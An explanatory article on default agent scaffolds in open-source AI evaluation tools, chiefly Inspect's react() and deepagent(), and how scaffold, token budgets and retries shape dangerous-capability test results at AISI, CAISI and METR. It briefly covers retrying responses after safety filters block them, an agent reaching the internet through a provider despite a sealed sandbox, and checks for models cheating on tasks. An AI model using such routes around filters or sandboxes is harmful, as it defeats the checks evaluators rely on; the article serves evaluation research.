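# Default agent scaffolds in open-source AI evaluation tools

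## What a default scaffold is and why a shared one matters

A default scaffold is the ready-made code that an AI testing tool uses to turn a language model into an agent if the tester changes nothing. A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The scaffold is software that carries out the commands the model writes, returns the results and lets the model continue, and the model and scaffold together make up the agent. Companies, universities and government institutes test agents to find out, for instance, whether they can break into computer systems or do long programming jobs unaided. Many of these testers use the same free tools, above all Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Inspect comes with a scaffold that testers can use as it is if they don't have time to build their own.

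A default scaffold that many testers share could improve testing by people who would otherwise have done it badly. At the same time, it could lead all its users to underrate the same models in the same way, and then to be reassured by their agreement.

### The parts of an agent test

A test of an agent needs a model, a scaffold, a task, an environment to work in, a scorer and a limit. The environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep the agent's actions from affecting real machines. The scorer is a program, or sometimes another model, that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The limit is often a token budget, which caps how many tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, a model may use on one attempt. METR, a research organisation, runs experiments that measure how long a task AI agents can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude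 Code and Codex* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million. The software also keeps a transcript of each attempt, a full log of messages, commands and results.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many agents on many benchmarks, defines the scaffold as "the prompts, tools, and control logic" around the model. Prompts are the standing instructions. Tools are the actions open to the model, such as running a shell command or searching the web. The control logic determines what input the model gets after each action, what to drop when the conversation gets too long, what to do if the model stops acting, and when to end the attempt.

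Getting these choices right is a large part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, which also includes repeated attempts and further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A model's shortfall is the gap between its score under a given scaffold and the best score it could reach at the same budget. Testers can't measure the shortfall directly because nobody knows the best scaffold. If they find a better scaffold, the gain in score at that budget gives them a minimum estimate of the shortfall.

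A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains in its definitions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

### One task, step by step

The simplest common scaffold is the ReAct loop, in which the model reasons, takes one action, sees the result and repeats. An example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation uses it for a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the player must find a hidden string of text called the flag. The tester supplies a short instruction, a shell tool and a to-do list, and the scorer passes the attempt if the submitted answer contains the flag.

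In an invented example, the sandbox holds a locked archive and a file of notes. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools and the challenge. The model writes that it should see which files are there, and requests the command that lists them. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again with the full conversation. The model tries to unpack the archive and finds that it needs a password. It reasons that the notes may hold a clue, prints them and gets a line of apparently random letters. It recognises a common encoding, decodes the line, uses the result to unpack the archive and reads the flag. It then submits the flag by calling a special tool, and the loop ends.

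A slightly different scaffold could have turned that pass into a fail. Models sometimes write that they are about to run a command and then don't run it. A loop that ends when the model runs no command would stop there, whereas Inspect's built-in agent prompts the model to continue. A very long file might have filled the context window, the most text a model can read at once, and the outcome would then depend on whether the scaffold ended the attempt or trimmed the conversation. More elaborate scaffolds do more work at each step. Before each action in METR's Triframe, one sub-agent gives advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action. This might catch a bad guess early, or it might use up the budget on deliberation.

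*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a model writes free-text "thoughts" between its actions. Thoughts don't affect the outside world, but they stay in the conversation and can hold a plan. On a text game of household chores, the method beat trained systems by 34 percentage points with only one or two examples in the prompt. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several lookups to answer, plain ReAct scored 27.4%, below the 29.4% of a model that reasoned without tools. A modest addition to the loop, which took the majority vote of many tool-free attempts whenever ReAct produced no answer, raised the score to 35.1%. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of a sample of ReAct's failures to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck in a loop of repeated thoughts and actions. They used PaLM-540B and a deliberately weak search tool, so the figures are a poor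 guide to current models.

### Inspect is a framework

Inspect is an evaluation framework, software that loads tasks, runs agents on them, scores the results and keeps logs. Its ReAct agent is one of many components and can be replaced. Inspect can also run Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. METR has run both on its Inspect infrastructure, where it also runs ReAct and Triframe. Two institutes that both use Inspect therefore don't necessarily share a scaffold, and the fact that "everyone uses Inspect" doesn't show that everyone has the same weakness. METR's sceptical readers raised a more relevant objection when they asked why it relied on ReAct and Triframe, given how much work the developers had put into Claude Code and Codex.

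The terms are easy to confuse. Some papers call the scaffold a harness, and Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the framework and "agent harness" for the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of one researcher's complaint that the explanations he heard at a major conference were inconsistent. The glossary further divides the agent's software into scaffolding (the instructions, tool descriptions and memory) and harness (the loop that calls the model), but adds that many products use "harness" for both.

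Frameworks can also have faults that affect every scaffold run on them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. The version of Inspect it used could not combine Gemini's built-in web search with other tools, so Starace had to patch it. Anyone testing that combination on that version would have hit the same problem under any scaffold. A bug like this has a definite fix, but it is much harder to notice when a scaffold works correctly and still gets less out of a model than another would.

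The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect under an open-source licence on 10 May 2024. It took its present name on 14 February 2025, according to a later addition to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. The package offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. METR ran its tests on Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, before moving to Inspect for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes Inspect as "widely-adopted".

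In the press release *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute promises "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, hopes for "high-quality evaluations across the board". These are separate aims, since everyone could run the same mediocre test.

The ready-made agent is meant to serve both aims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Basics* describes it as an agent that will get through a new task competently, a baseline for people building their own agents, and "a sound basis for comparison" of models over time and across providers. Scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects the models and not the way they were tested. A common scaffold removes one obvious threat to comparability, but changing the scaffold can still help one model more than another, or help one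 and harm another. METR mentions preliminary signs of this model-by-scaffold interaction, with Opus 4.5 doing better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. How much model rankings change with the scaffold seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. On a measure of ranking stability, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) gives values from 0.15 for one set of web tasks to 0.85 for a set of research-reproduction tasks, with wide uncertainty at the low end.

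### Two hypotheses

The quality hypothesis is that a shared default improves the work of the least careful evaluators. If so, people with little time or skill should have smaller shortfalls with the default than with a scaffold they built themselves. Evidence that a hastily written agent loop does just as well would count against the hypothesis. A shared default could also lower quality elsewhere if capable teams settled for it instead of building better scaffolds.

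The blind-spot hypothesis is that a shared default scaffold makes many evaluators miss the same capabilities. Comparing their results does not reveal this shared blind spot, because they all used the same scaffold. If the hypothesis is true, changing the scaffold while holding the model, tasks and token budget fixed should turn failures into successes, and the recovered tasks should be largely the same for everyone who had used the default. The hypothesis would be doubtful if careful attempts at better scaffolds kept producing no gains beyond chance variation between runs.

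When evaluators share a scaffold, their agreement does not show that their score measures the model better than a score from a different scaffold. In a hypothetical example, three institutes test the same model on the same 100 tasks with the same default scaffold, and each reports 40%, while a fourth uses a different scaffold and reports 60%. The three matching results are good evidence only that each institute ran the test properly and that luck plays a small part in the score, so they do not make the fourth an outlier. Averaging them would make the 40% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%.

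The fourth result needs checking too. That institute may have allowed a larger token budget, let the model submit several answers and told it which were wrong, or left the solutions where the agent could find them. A gap of 20 points is unlikely to be chance with 100 tasks, where a score of 40% has a standard error of about five points. With 20 tasks the standard error would be about eleven points, and the gap could well be chance. If the result holds up, the model can do the extra tasks, however often it fails them under the default scaffold.

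Suppose that one of the three institutes would otherwise have written a clumsy scaffold and reported 25%. The default raised its score by 15 points but still left it 20 points below what the model could do. Both hypotheses hold in this case, because the quality hypothesis compares the default with what a careless tester would have done, while the blind-spot hypothesis compares it with the model's full ability.

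Scaffolds with equal scores can also solve different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research from its code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% under two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Since the totals match, each scaffold must have solved six tasks that the other missed, so together they solved 38. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model resolved 184 software issues with at least one of five scaffolds, but only 147 with the best single scaffold. These figures overstate the effect of scaffolds by an unknown amount, because agents vary from run to run and five tries with the same scaffold would also solve more than one try.

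### What "floor" can mean

People who defend default scaffolds often say that they provide a floor, but the word has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is a minimum standard of testing effort. The EU's AI Code of Practice sets such a standard. Its signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), and must match what potential misusers could manage. That is much more demanding than running a framework's default unchanged.

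A floor can also mean a score that the model can at least reach. Starace reports that METR treats its published measurements as reasonable lower bounds. Even a careless test gives a lower bound, though a lower one than a careful test would, provided that the successes are genuine and the model did not cheat or already know the answers. A lower bound cannot show that a model lacks an ability, and a default scaffold's reputation as a decent minimum of effort does not bring the bound closer to the model's limit. Starace found that changing the scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points.

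Governments care about the difference because safety decisions increasingly depend on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger precautions must follow. These decisions require knowing what an agent can accomplish under favourable conditions, which *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes from its average performance. An attacker can use a different scaffold from the evaluator's. Underestimating an agent can also prevent the testing that would have corrected the estimate. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves in-depth testing with full elicitation for models whose hazardous abilities the preliminary tests "cannot rule out". If the preliminary threshold were 50% in the invented case, the three institutes using the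 default scaffold would clear the model without in-depth testing.

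## What Inspect's default scaffold does when nobody changes it

Inspect's ready-made agent is a function called react(). It runs only if the evaluator's code calls it, and any setting the call leaves out takes its default value. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* is the manual page for the function, and the institute's *inspect_ai.agent* lists each setting with its default. Together they are enough to work out what an unmodified run does. Neither includes scores, so everything below about how a default might raise or lower a result is inferred from the documented behaviour. Only experiments can show how large the effects are.

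### The prompt and the loop

The model first sees a system prompt made up of several parts. One is the evaluator's own text, such as a few sentences explaining that the model is playing capture the flag. react() then adds a general prompt, which describes the model as an assistant "attempting to submit the best possible answer". This prompt also includes instructions to do some reasoning before each action and to call a tool named submit() once the model has an answer. Another part, about handing work to other agents, appears only in systems with several agents.

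An evaluator who supplies a prompt in the ordinary way replaces only the first layer of the default prompt. Removing each of the others takes a separate step, so someone who thinks they wrote the whole prompt may still be running default text. That text doesn't mention a token budget, a time limit or the number of answers allowed. If a model gets only one answer and the evaluator's instructions don't say so, it might submit before checking its work.

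The loop then runs as in the earlier capture-the-flag example until the model calls submit(). When a message contains no tool call, react() reminds the model to proceed using its best judgement, or to submit if it has finished.

This reminder is probably the default's most useful feature for a hurried evaluator. Inspect also has a simpler helper, which runs the model until it stops calling tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Protocol*, an early version of the manual, uses that helper in its example of a custom web-research agent. Anyone who copied the example for a long task would have an agent that quits the first time the model says it will run a command but doesn't call the tool. If, hypothetically, this happened on 2% of steps, about 55% of 40-step runs would end early (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), though current models may make this mistake much less often. The failure is easy to overlook when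 writing a loop for the first time, and here the default plausibly does what the quality hypothesis predicts.

### What stays off unless the evaluator turns it on

By default, the model gets one attempt, so submitting a wrong flag ends the run and fails the task. An evaluator can allow more attempts, in which case react() scores each answer and lets the model continue after a wrong one. A model that succeeds on 40% of independent tries would succeed at least once in three tries 78% of the time. Attempts within one run aren't independent, because the model continues in the same conversation with its earlier mistake still in context, so the real gain could be much smaller. It could also be larger, since learning that an answer is wrong is a useful hint.

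A single attempt can understate ability on tasks where people could check the result and try again. Someone trying a stolen password finds out at once whether it works, and the UK AI Security Institute makes a similar point about an engineer who can run tests after each attempted fix. But on a question with only a few possible answers, extra attempts would mostly reward guessing.

By default, the run ends when the conversation fills the context window, and the log records the reason. If each step adds 2,500 tokens of reasoning and tool output, a model with a 200,000-token window would get 80 steps, and one with a million-token window would get 400. This default should matter most on long tasks and for models with small windows. A run that ends this way will usually fail if the scorer needs a submitted answer, but it might still pass if the scorer checks files that the agent has already written.

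A token budget can end the run before the context window fills. The loop resends the whole conversation at every step, so if the budget counts everything the model reads, token use grows much faster than the conversation does. In the same example, 80 steps use about 8 million tokens, and a budget of 5 million would stop the run after about 60 steps, before the missing protection against a full window could affect it.

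Evaluators can turn on truncation or compaction to handle long conversations. Truncation cuts the conversation by roughly 30% when it overflows the context window. Compaction shortens what the model sees, for example by keeping only the latest tool results or by replacing older messages with a summary, while the full history stays in the log. Once enabled, compaction starts by default at 90% of the window, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Both methods lose detail, and a model that no longer sees which approaches have failed may try them again.

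By default, react() does not retry after a refusal. Model providers run filters that block some requests, and a borderline request may get through on a second try. Evaluators can turn on retries, but react() then retries only when the provider reports that a filter stopped the response. If the model declines in ordinary text, react() sends the standard reminder to continue.

These refusals are probably most common in tests of hacking or dangerous biology, where underestimating a model matters most. Counting refusals as failures is right for measuring what the public can get from a product, but it would understate what the model can do or what a patient attacker could get out of it.

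**The only default tool is submit().** The evaluator chooses any others. The manual's capture-the-flag example supplies a shell and a text editor, but another team could add a web browser or leave out the editor. Two teams can both run react() unchanged and still give the same model quite different capabilities, so "we used Inspect's default agent" doesn't fully describe a test. Some shortfalls therefore result from the evaluator's choice of tools rather than the scaffold, even when several teams leave out the same tool.

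### The claim that ReAct is hard to beat

The UK AI Security Institute says evaluators should measure more complex agents against ReAct as a baseline. It adds that beating a ReAct agent by hand-tuning can be "surprisingly difficult" when the tasks are diverse. If that were generally true, the blind-spot hypothesis would be much weaker, because evaluators who kept the default would miss little.

The manual gives no experiment, citation or worked comparison to support the claim. Its wording hasn't changed since the early version that first documented react(), although the models people run under react() have changed a great deal. The claim may well reflect experience, since the Institute's staff have built many agents, but a reader can't tell which models or tasks that experience covers.

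The claim also covers only tuning by hand and performance across a diverse set of tasks. An automated search over scaffolds could do better without contradicting it. A scaffold that clearly beat ReAct on hacking but lost to it on web research might come out level overall, yet a government interested in hacking would be better off using that scaffold. The Institute recommends ReAct as a baseline for other agents, so an evaluator who runs only react() has nothing to compare with the baseline.

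### From basic_agent() to react(), and the changes in 2026

Inspect's first built-in agent was basic_agent(), which arrived in version 0.3.28 on 14 September 2024. It had a ReAct loop, allowed several attempts, and urged the model to continue when it gave up or got stuck. react() came later, as part of a redesign that the Institute calls the agent protocol. Under the protocol, an agent handles only the conversation and the model's latest output, so the same agent can run a whole task, act as a tool for another model, or take over a conversation from another agent. For one agent working on one task, react() kept the essentials of basic_agent()'s loop.

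basic_agent() did not disappear. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) includes a fix to it from 16 May 2026, which made it accept an empty answer. An evaluation written in 2024 may therefore still run the older agent, and a report that mentions only "Inspect's basic agent" leaves some doubt about which function it means.

In the changelog's entries from the end of January 2026 onwards, react() keeps the defaults described above, including the single attempt and the missing truncation. Its behaviour still changed in smaller ways:

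- Since 28 February, react() has ended a run once the model has refused three times without calling submit().
- On 30 May, the Institute strengthened its "agent prompts" to encourage models to make independent tool calls in parallel. The entry leaves open which agents' prompts it means.
- Until 30 August, Inspect cut off submitted answers that were longer than its limit on tool output.

The last of these is a small, documented example of a problem that users of the same default can all miss. It could have removed the end of a long written answer before scoring, but it would not have affected short answers, such as a flag or a number.

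A related fault affected evaluators who had turned on retries after refusals. If they also stored model outputs to save money, a retry could return the stored refusal instead of a new response. The Institute fixed this on 21 August. The same script could therefore run a slightly different scaffold in January and in September, so a careful report would give the version of Inspect as well as the name of the agent.

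Inspect's biggest addition in 2026 was deepagent(), a second ready-made agent released on 27 April. It builds on react() and, according to the Institute, combines patterns that Claude Code and Codex made popular. It changes most of the react() defaults that might lower scores on long or sensitive tasks.

| Setting | react() | deepagent() |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model may submit | 1 | 1 |
| Retries after a filter blocks a response | None | 3 |
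| Conversation nearing the context window | No action; the run ends when the window is full | Automatic compaction |
| Memory tool | Only if the evaluator adds one | On |
| Planning list | Only if the evaluator adds one | On |
| Helper agents | Only if the evaluator adds them | One each for research, planning and general work |
| Web search | Only if the evaluator adds it | Off, but available as an option |

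The Institute recommends deepagent() for complex, multi-step tasks, presumably because it thinks these features help there. It publishes no comparison of the two agents alongside the settings, so its recommendation is no better evidence than the claim about hand-tuning. The table does show that "Inspect's default" can describe agents that behave differently. Two evaluators could each use a built-in agent unchanged, and one agent would stop when its context window filled while the other would compact its history and continue.

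### Defaults that come with a benchmark

react() sets no limit on time, tokens or the number of messages. Those limits belong to the task, and so the author of a benchmark decides much of what an unmodified run does. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* is a good example. Inspect Evals is the collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, and PaperBench, which OpenAI published, asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The Inspect version is a port, a rewriting of the benchmark for different software, and its developers still mark it as work in progress.

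The port runs react() with four tools (a shell, Python, a text editor and a web browser). By default, it stops after 100 messages and sets no token limit. Each action normally takes two messages, one from the model and one with the result, so an agent that takes one action at a time has just under 50 actions to read a paper, write the code, run the experiments and produce a script that repeats them. For most models, the message limit seems to be the setting most likely to lower a score, and an evaluator who never opened the task's options might not know it was there.

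The port also turns on truncation, which react() leaves off. The manual warns that truncation can interfere with the message limit, because it removes old messages and may keep the count below the limit. A model with a small context window could overflow it, lose about 30% of the conversation and then have room for more messages, while a model with a large window would stop at 100. Under nominally equal limits, the model with the smaller window could therefore take more actions with less of its earlier work in context. This effect is probably unintended, and it would make comparisons between models harder to interpret.

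The original agent differs from the port in several ways that could affect scores:

- The original gives the model an update every five steps, with reminders about the time left and about saving its work with the version-control program git. The port gives none.
- The original treats Anthropic's models and some of OpenAI's specially. The port treats all models alike, which is simpler but could take away more from one model than from another.
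- The original runs the agent's finished script in a fresh container. The port runs it where the agent worked, so packages that the agent installed by hand are still there. A script that would fail on a clean machine could pass.

The first two differences would probably lower scores under the port and the third would raise them, so the net effect is unclear. According to Inspect Evals, the port's agent was chosen for simplicity and ease of maintenance, while the original is better suited to long runs. The net effect can't be measured yet because the port has only a placeholder scorer and cannot produce real PaperBench scores.

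The example capture-the-flag agent on the react() documentation page allows three attempts, while react() allows one by default. An evaluator who copied the example would run a more lenient test than one who called react() directly, and both could truthfully report that they had followed the Institute's documentation.

### Replacing the default

Evaluators can change parts of react(). They can supply a function that generates several possible next steps and picks the best, or one that decides after every step whether the agent should go on. They can also write a new agent and run it on the same tasks with the same scorers. Inspect includes an agent that gives a person a command line in the sandbox, so evaluators can measure how well people do on the task.

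Inspect's agent bridge can run agents built with other software, and the UK AI Security Institute gives AutoGen and LangChain as examples. The outside program makes its usual model requests, and the bridge intercepts them and sends them to the model under test. A second version of the bridge works for programs that run inside the sandbox, such as Claude Code. The evaluator keeps Inspect's tasks, scoring and logs but uses a different scaffold.

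However, a bridged agent isn't always identical to the same agent running on its own. Since 6 June 2026, the bridge has by default ignored the model settings that the outside program requests, including the amount of reasoning and the maximum reply length, and used the evaluation's own settings instead. The Institute sensibly reasons that a scaffold's settings may have been chosen for a different model from the one under test. But if the evaluator doesn't set the amount of reasoning, the model uses its provider's default, which may be less than the scaffold's designers intended.

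Since 9 August, the sandbox version has also blocked the model provider's web search and code execution unless the evaluator allows them. Without this restriction, an agent in a sealed sandbox could reach the internet through the provider. The restriction is right for a security test, but it means a developer's scaffold may have fewer tools in Inspect than on a programmer's computer.

Bugs in the bridge can do more damage than its defaults. Codex sends some tools to newer OpenAI models in an unusual format, and until 29 July the bridge dropped them. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the model then "received no tools". An evaluator would probably notice an agent that couldn't act, but a missing option or a lower reasoning setting is much harder to see and would make the outside scaffold look worse than it is. If Claude Code or Codex fails to beat react() inside Inspect, the bridge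 could be part of the reason.

A package called Inspect SWE runs both Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect, so evaluators don't have to set up the bridge themselves. Its defaults have also changed. According to its release notes (Meridian Labs, 2026), the package began using Claude Code version 2.1.3 by default on 31 January, to avoid a compaction bug that Anthropic had not yet fixed, and went back to downloading the latest stable version on 10 February. Under that default, Anthropic can change the scaffold between two runs of the same script by publishing a release, so an evaluator comparing models tested some weeks apart would have to set the same version by hand.

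## Which evaluators use shared scaffolds, and what they change

Many evaluators run Inspect, but few say they use its default scaffold. The clearest case is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, which reports using Inspect's built-in agent. METR picks a scaffold for each model. AISI keeps to one simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, but doesn't name the scaffold in its 2026 posts on hacking ability.

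### Who runs Inspect

AISI says it uses Inspect for many of its own tests of the most advanced models, and that other government institutions, which it does not name, have adopted it. METR has built its cloud testing system on Inspect, and one of its engineers calls the framework "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect.

*Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI agents, is replacing an in-house framework that had run tens of thousands of samples. Apollo had found it painful to rewrite its tests for partners who used other software, and it saw little point in every team building its own secure sandboxes. It also worried that switching would mean losing control over design decisions and waiting longer for new features. These considerations all concern the framework, which Apollo could adopt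 without using react(), and Apollo doesn't say which scaffold it uses.

For a Cambridge master's thesis on hacking agents, Heckel (2024) used Inspect to log experiments and review results, but built the agents with LlamaIndex, a separate open-source library. A count of Inspect's users would include this thesis, although Inspect's default agent had no effect on its scores.

### CAISI runs the built-in agent

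For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran agent tests on the Chinese open-weight model "with Inspect's built-in ReAct agent". CAISI had used the same agent two months earlier to test another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and explained then that it controlled the scaffold and token budgets "to ensure comparability".

CAISI makes exceptions. For ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it tuned the ReAct agent to match the benchmark's official version and allowed the model 300 messages per task. On mathematics questions, it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI doesn't mention similar help for GLM-5.2 on the agent tests, where the scaffold probably matters more.

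CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 489 real software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. CAISI doesn't separate the effects of the three, and a larger token budget alone might close the gap.

The choice of scaffold could affect CAISI's conclusions about countries as well as models. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found it about eight months behind. CAISI points to benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's list to explain the difference. If Inspect's plain loop also lowers V4 Pro's scores more than those of its American rivals, the scaffold would account for some of the gap. It can't account for the whole gap, because V4 Pro scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a model can answer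 without running commands.

### METR chooses a scaffold for each model

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks. It uses these to pick a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and to fix failures that seem unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs each main task six times. Afterwards, its staff check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens. This should produce smaller shortfalls than running one default scaffold on everything. However, because the development set is small, METR could still pick the wrong scaffold by chance. Two models' scores may also come from different scaffolds.

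When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect in January 2026, it tested five models on the same tasks in both. The table gives each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR repeated the comparison for three of the models on its new set of tasks.

| 50% time horizon (minutes) | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
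|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | Not reported | Not reported |

These estimates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 under Inspect runs from 106 to 1,258 minutes. METR therefore also compared each model's scores task by task, a more sensitive test, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. If the move had made no difference, two or more of the five tests would be significant only about 2% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and performed slightly better with Vivaria's version.

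The effect was small, though. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, and o3's disadvantage under Inspect disappeared on the new tasks. The comparison is good evidence that an evaluator can change frameworks without changing its results much. It provides little evidence about react(), because METR doesn't say in its account of the move whether its ReAct scaffold is Inspect's react() or its own version.

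METR changed its tasks at the same time, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. METR attributes most of the movement in its published estimates to the new tasks and to chance. The figures for o3 support this. The new tasks alone raised its horizon under Vivaria from 94 to 116 minutes, and the switch to Inspect then added three more. GPT-5's published estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, but GPT-5 was not among the five models in the comparison, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the framework. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current estimates differ from these.

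### AISI fixes a small budget and a simple scaffold

AISI set out the trade-off most openly in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which covers its "narrow" cyber tasks. These are self-contained exercises such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate times for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model would complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

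AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and runs the agent in what it calls a "simple agent scaffold". It says this setup "understates what models can do" with more tokens and stronger scaffolds. However, the setup lets AISI compare models over time. The token cap is also needed because without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Even with the cap, the tasks are becoming too easy. Only six take experts eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

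AISI estimated in November 2025 that these horizons doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model moves the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI notes that METR's data on software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. This agreement is more informative than agreement between two users of the same default scaffold, because METR adapts its scaffold to each model and AISI doesn't. But the two agree only on the speed of progress, and both could underestimate the level of ability by similar amounts.

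Models tested under identical conditions may still not be comparable. AISI found that recent models benefit more than older ones from larger budgets, so a fixed cap probably limits recent models more. Progress would then be faster than results under the cap suggest.

The simple scaffold may distort the trend in the opposite direction. On SWE-bench, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a simple ReAct agent with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside AISI. The outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, but the gap has since narrowed. If the same happened in hacking, the simple scaffold understated older models' abilities more than newer models', and part of the measured growth comes from newer models needing less help from a scaffold. AISI isn't sure why the gap narrowed. Scaffolds may matter less than before,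 but the benchmark may also have become too easy, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the latest models. It isn't clear which of the two distortions is larger.

AISI has partly checked the effect of the token cap. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly equal to Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on 70 tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The matches stayed the same when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks at 50 million tokens, so the cap seems to matter little for deciding which models are roughly equal. AISI reports no such check with a different scaffold. It did no tuning for the open-weight models and thinks this probably led it to underestimate them slightly.

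CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The two institutes used different tasks, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the result holds across scaffolds, because CAISI used versions of Inspect's ReAct agent and AISI's simple scaffold may be much the same.

### The same institute with forty times the budget

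AISI allows a far larger token budget on its cyber ranges, simulated company networks that an agent has to attack in a long series of steps. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that performance would keep improving with more. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

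AISI therefore sets its token budget according to what it wants to measure. The Decoder reports that for Mythos Preview, AISI used 2.5 million tokens on easier capture-the-flag challenges, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on the range. The small budget suits tracking a trend over time, while the larger ones come closer to measuring what a well-funded attacker could do.

In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 2.5 million would have stopped it after about 3% of that. AISI cautioned that better scaffolding or a bigger budget could improve the results. The two models that succeeded every time could only have won faster or with fewer tokens. The caution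 matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run and might have done better in another scaffold.

When a run on the ranges stalls, AISI similarly can't tell from the agent's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A scaffold with better memory might fix the second problem but probably not the first.

### What the reports leave out

Some reports don't name the scaffold. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the token limit for the cyber range The Last Ones, but no scaffold for either that range or ExploitBench. CAISI probably reused its tuned ReAct agent for ExploitBench. Without the scaffold, it is harder to explain why GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this report and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The difference could be due to chance, a change to the agent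 or a different way of calculating the score.

CAISI's own reports name the agent and the budget, but they omit the version of Inspect, the tools and whether the agent truncated long conversations. These settings affect how much an agent can do with a given budget. CAISI counts weighted tokens: output counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including text the model has already read, counts at a further 2%. It allows 1 million weighted tokens per capture-the-flag task, which looks smaller than AISI's 2.5 million ordinary tokens, but the two are counted differently.

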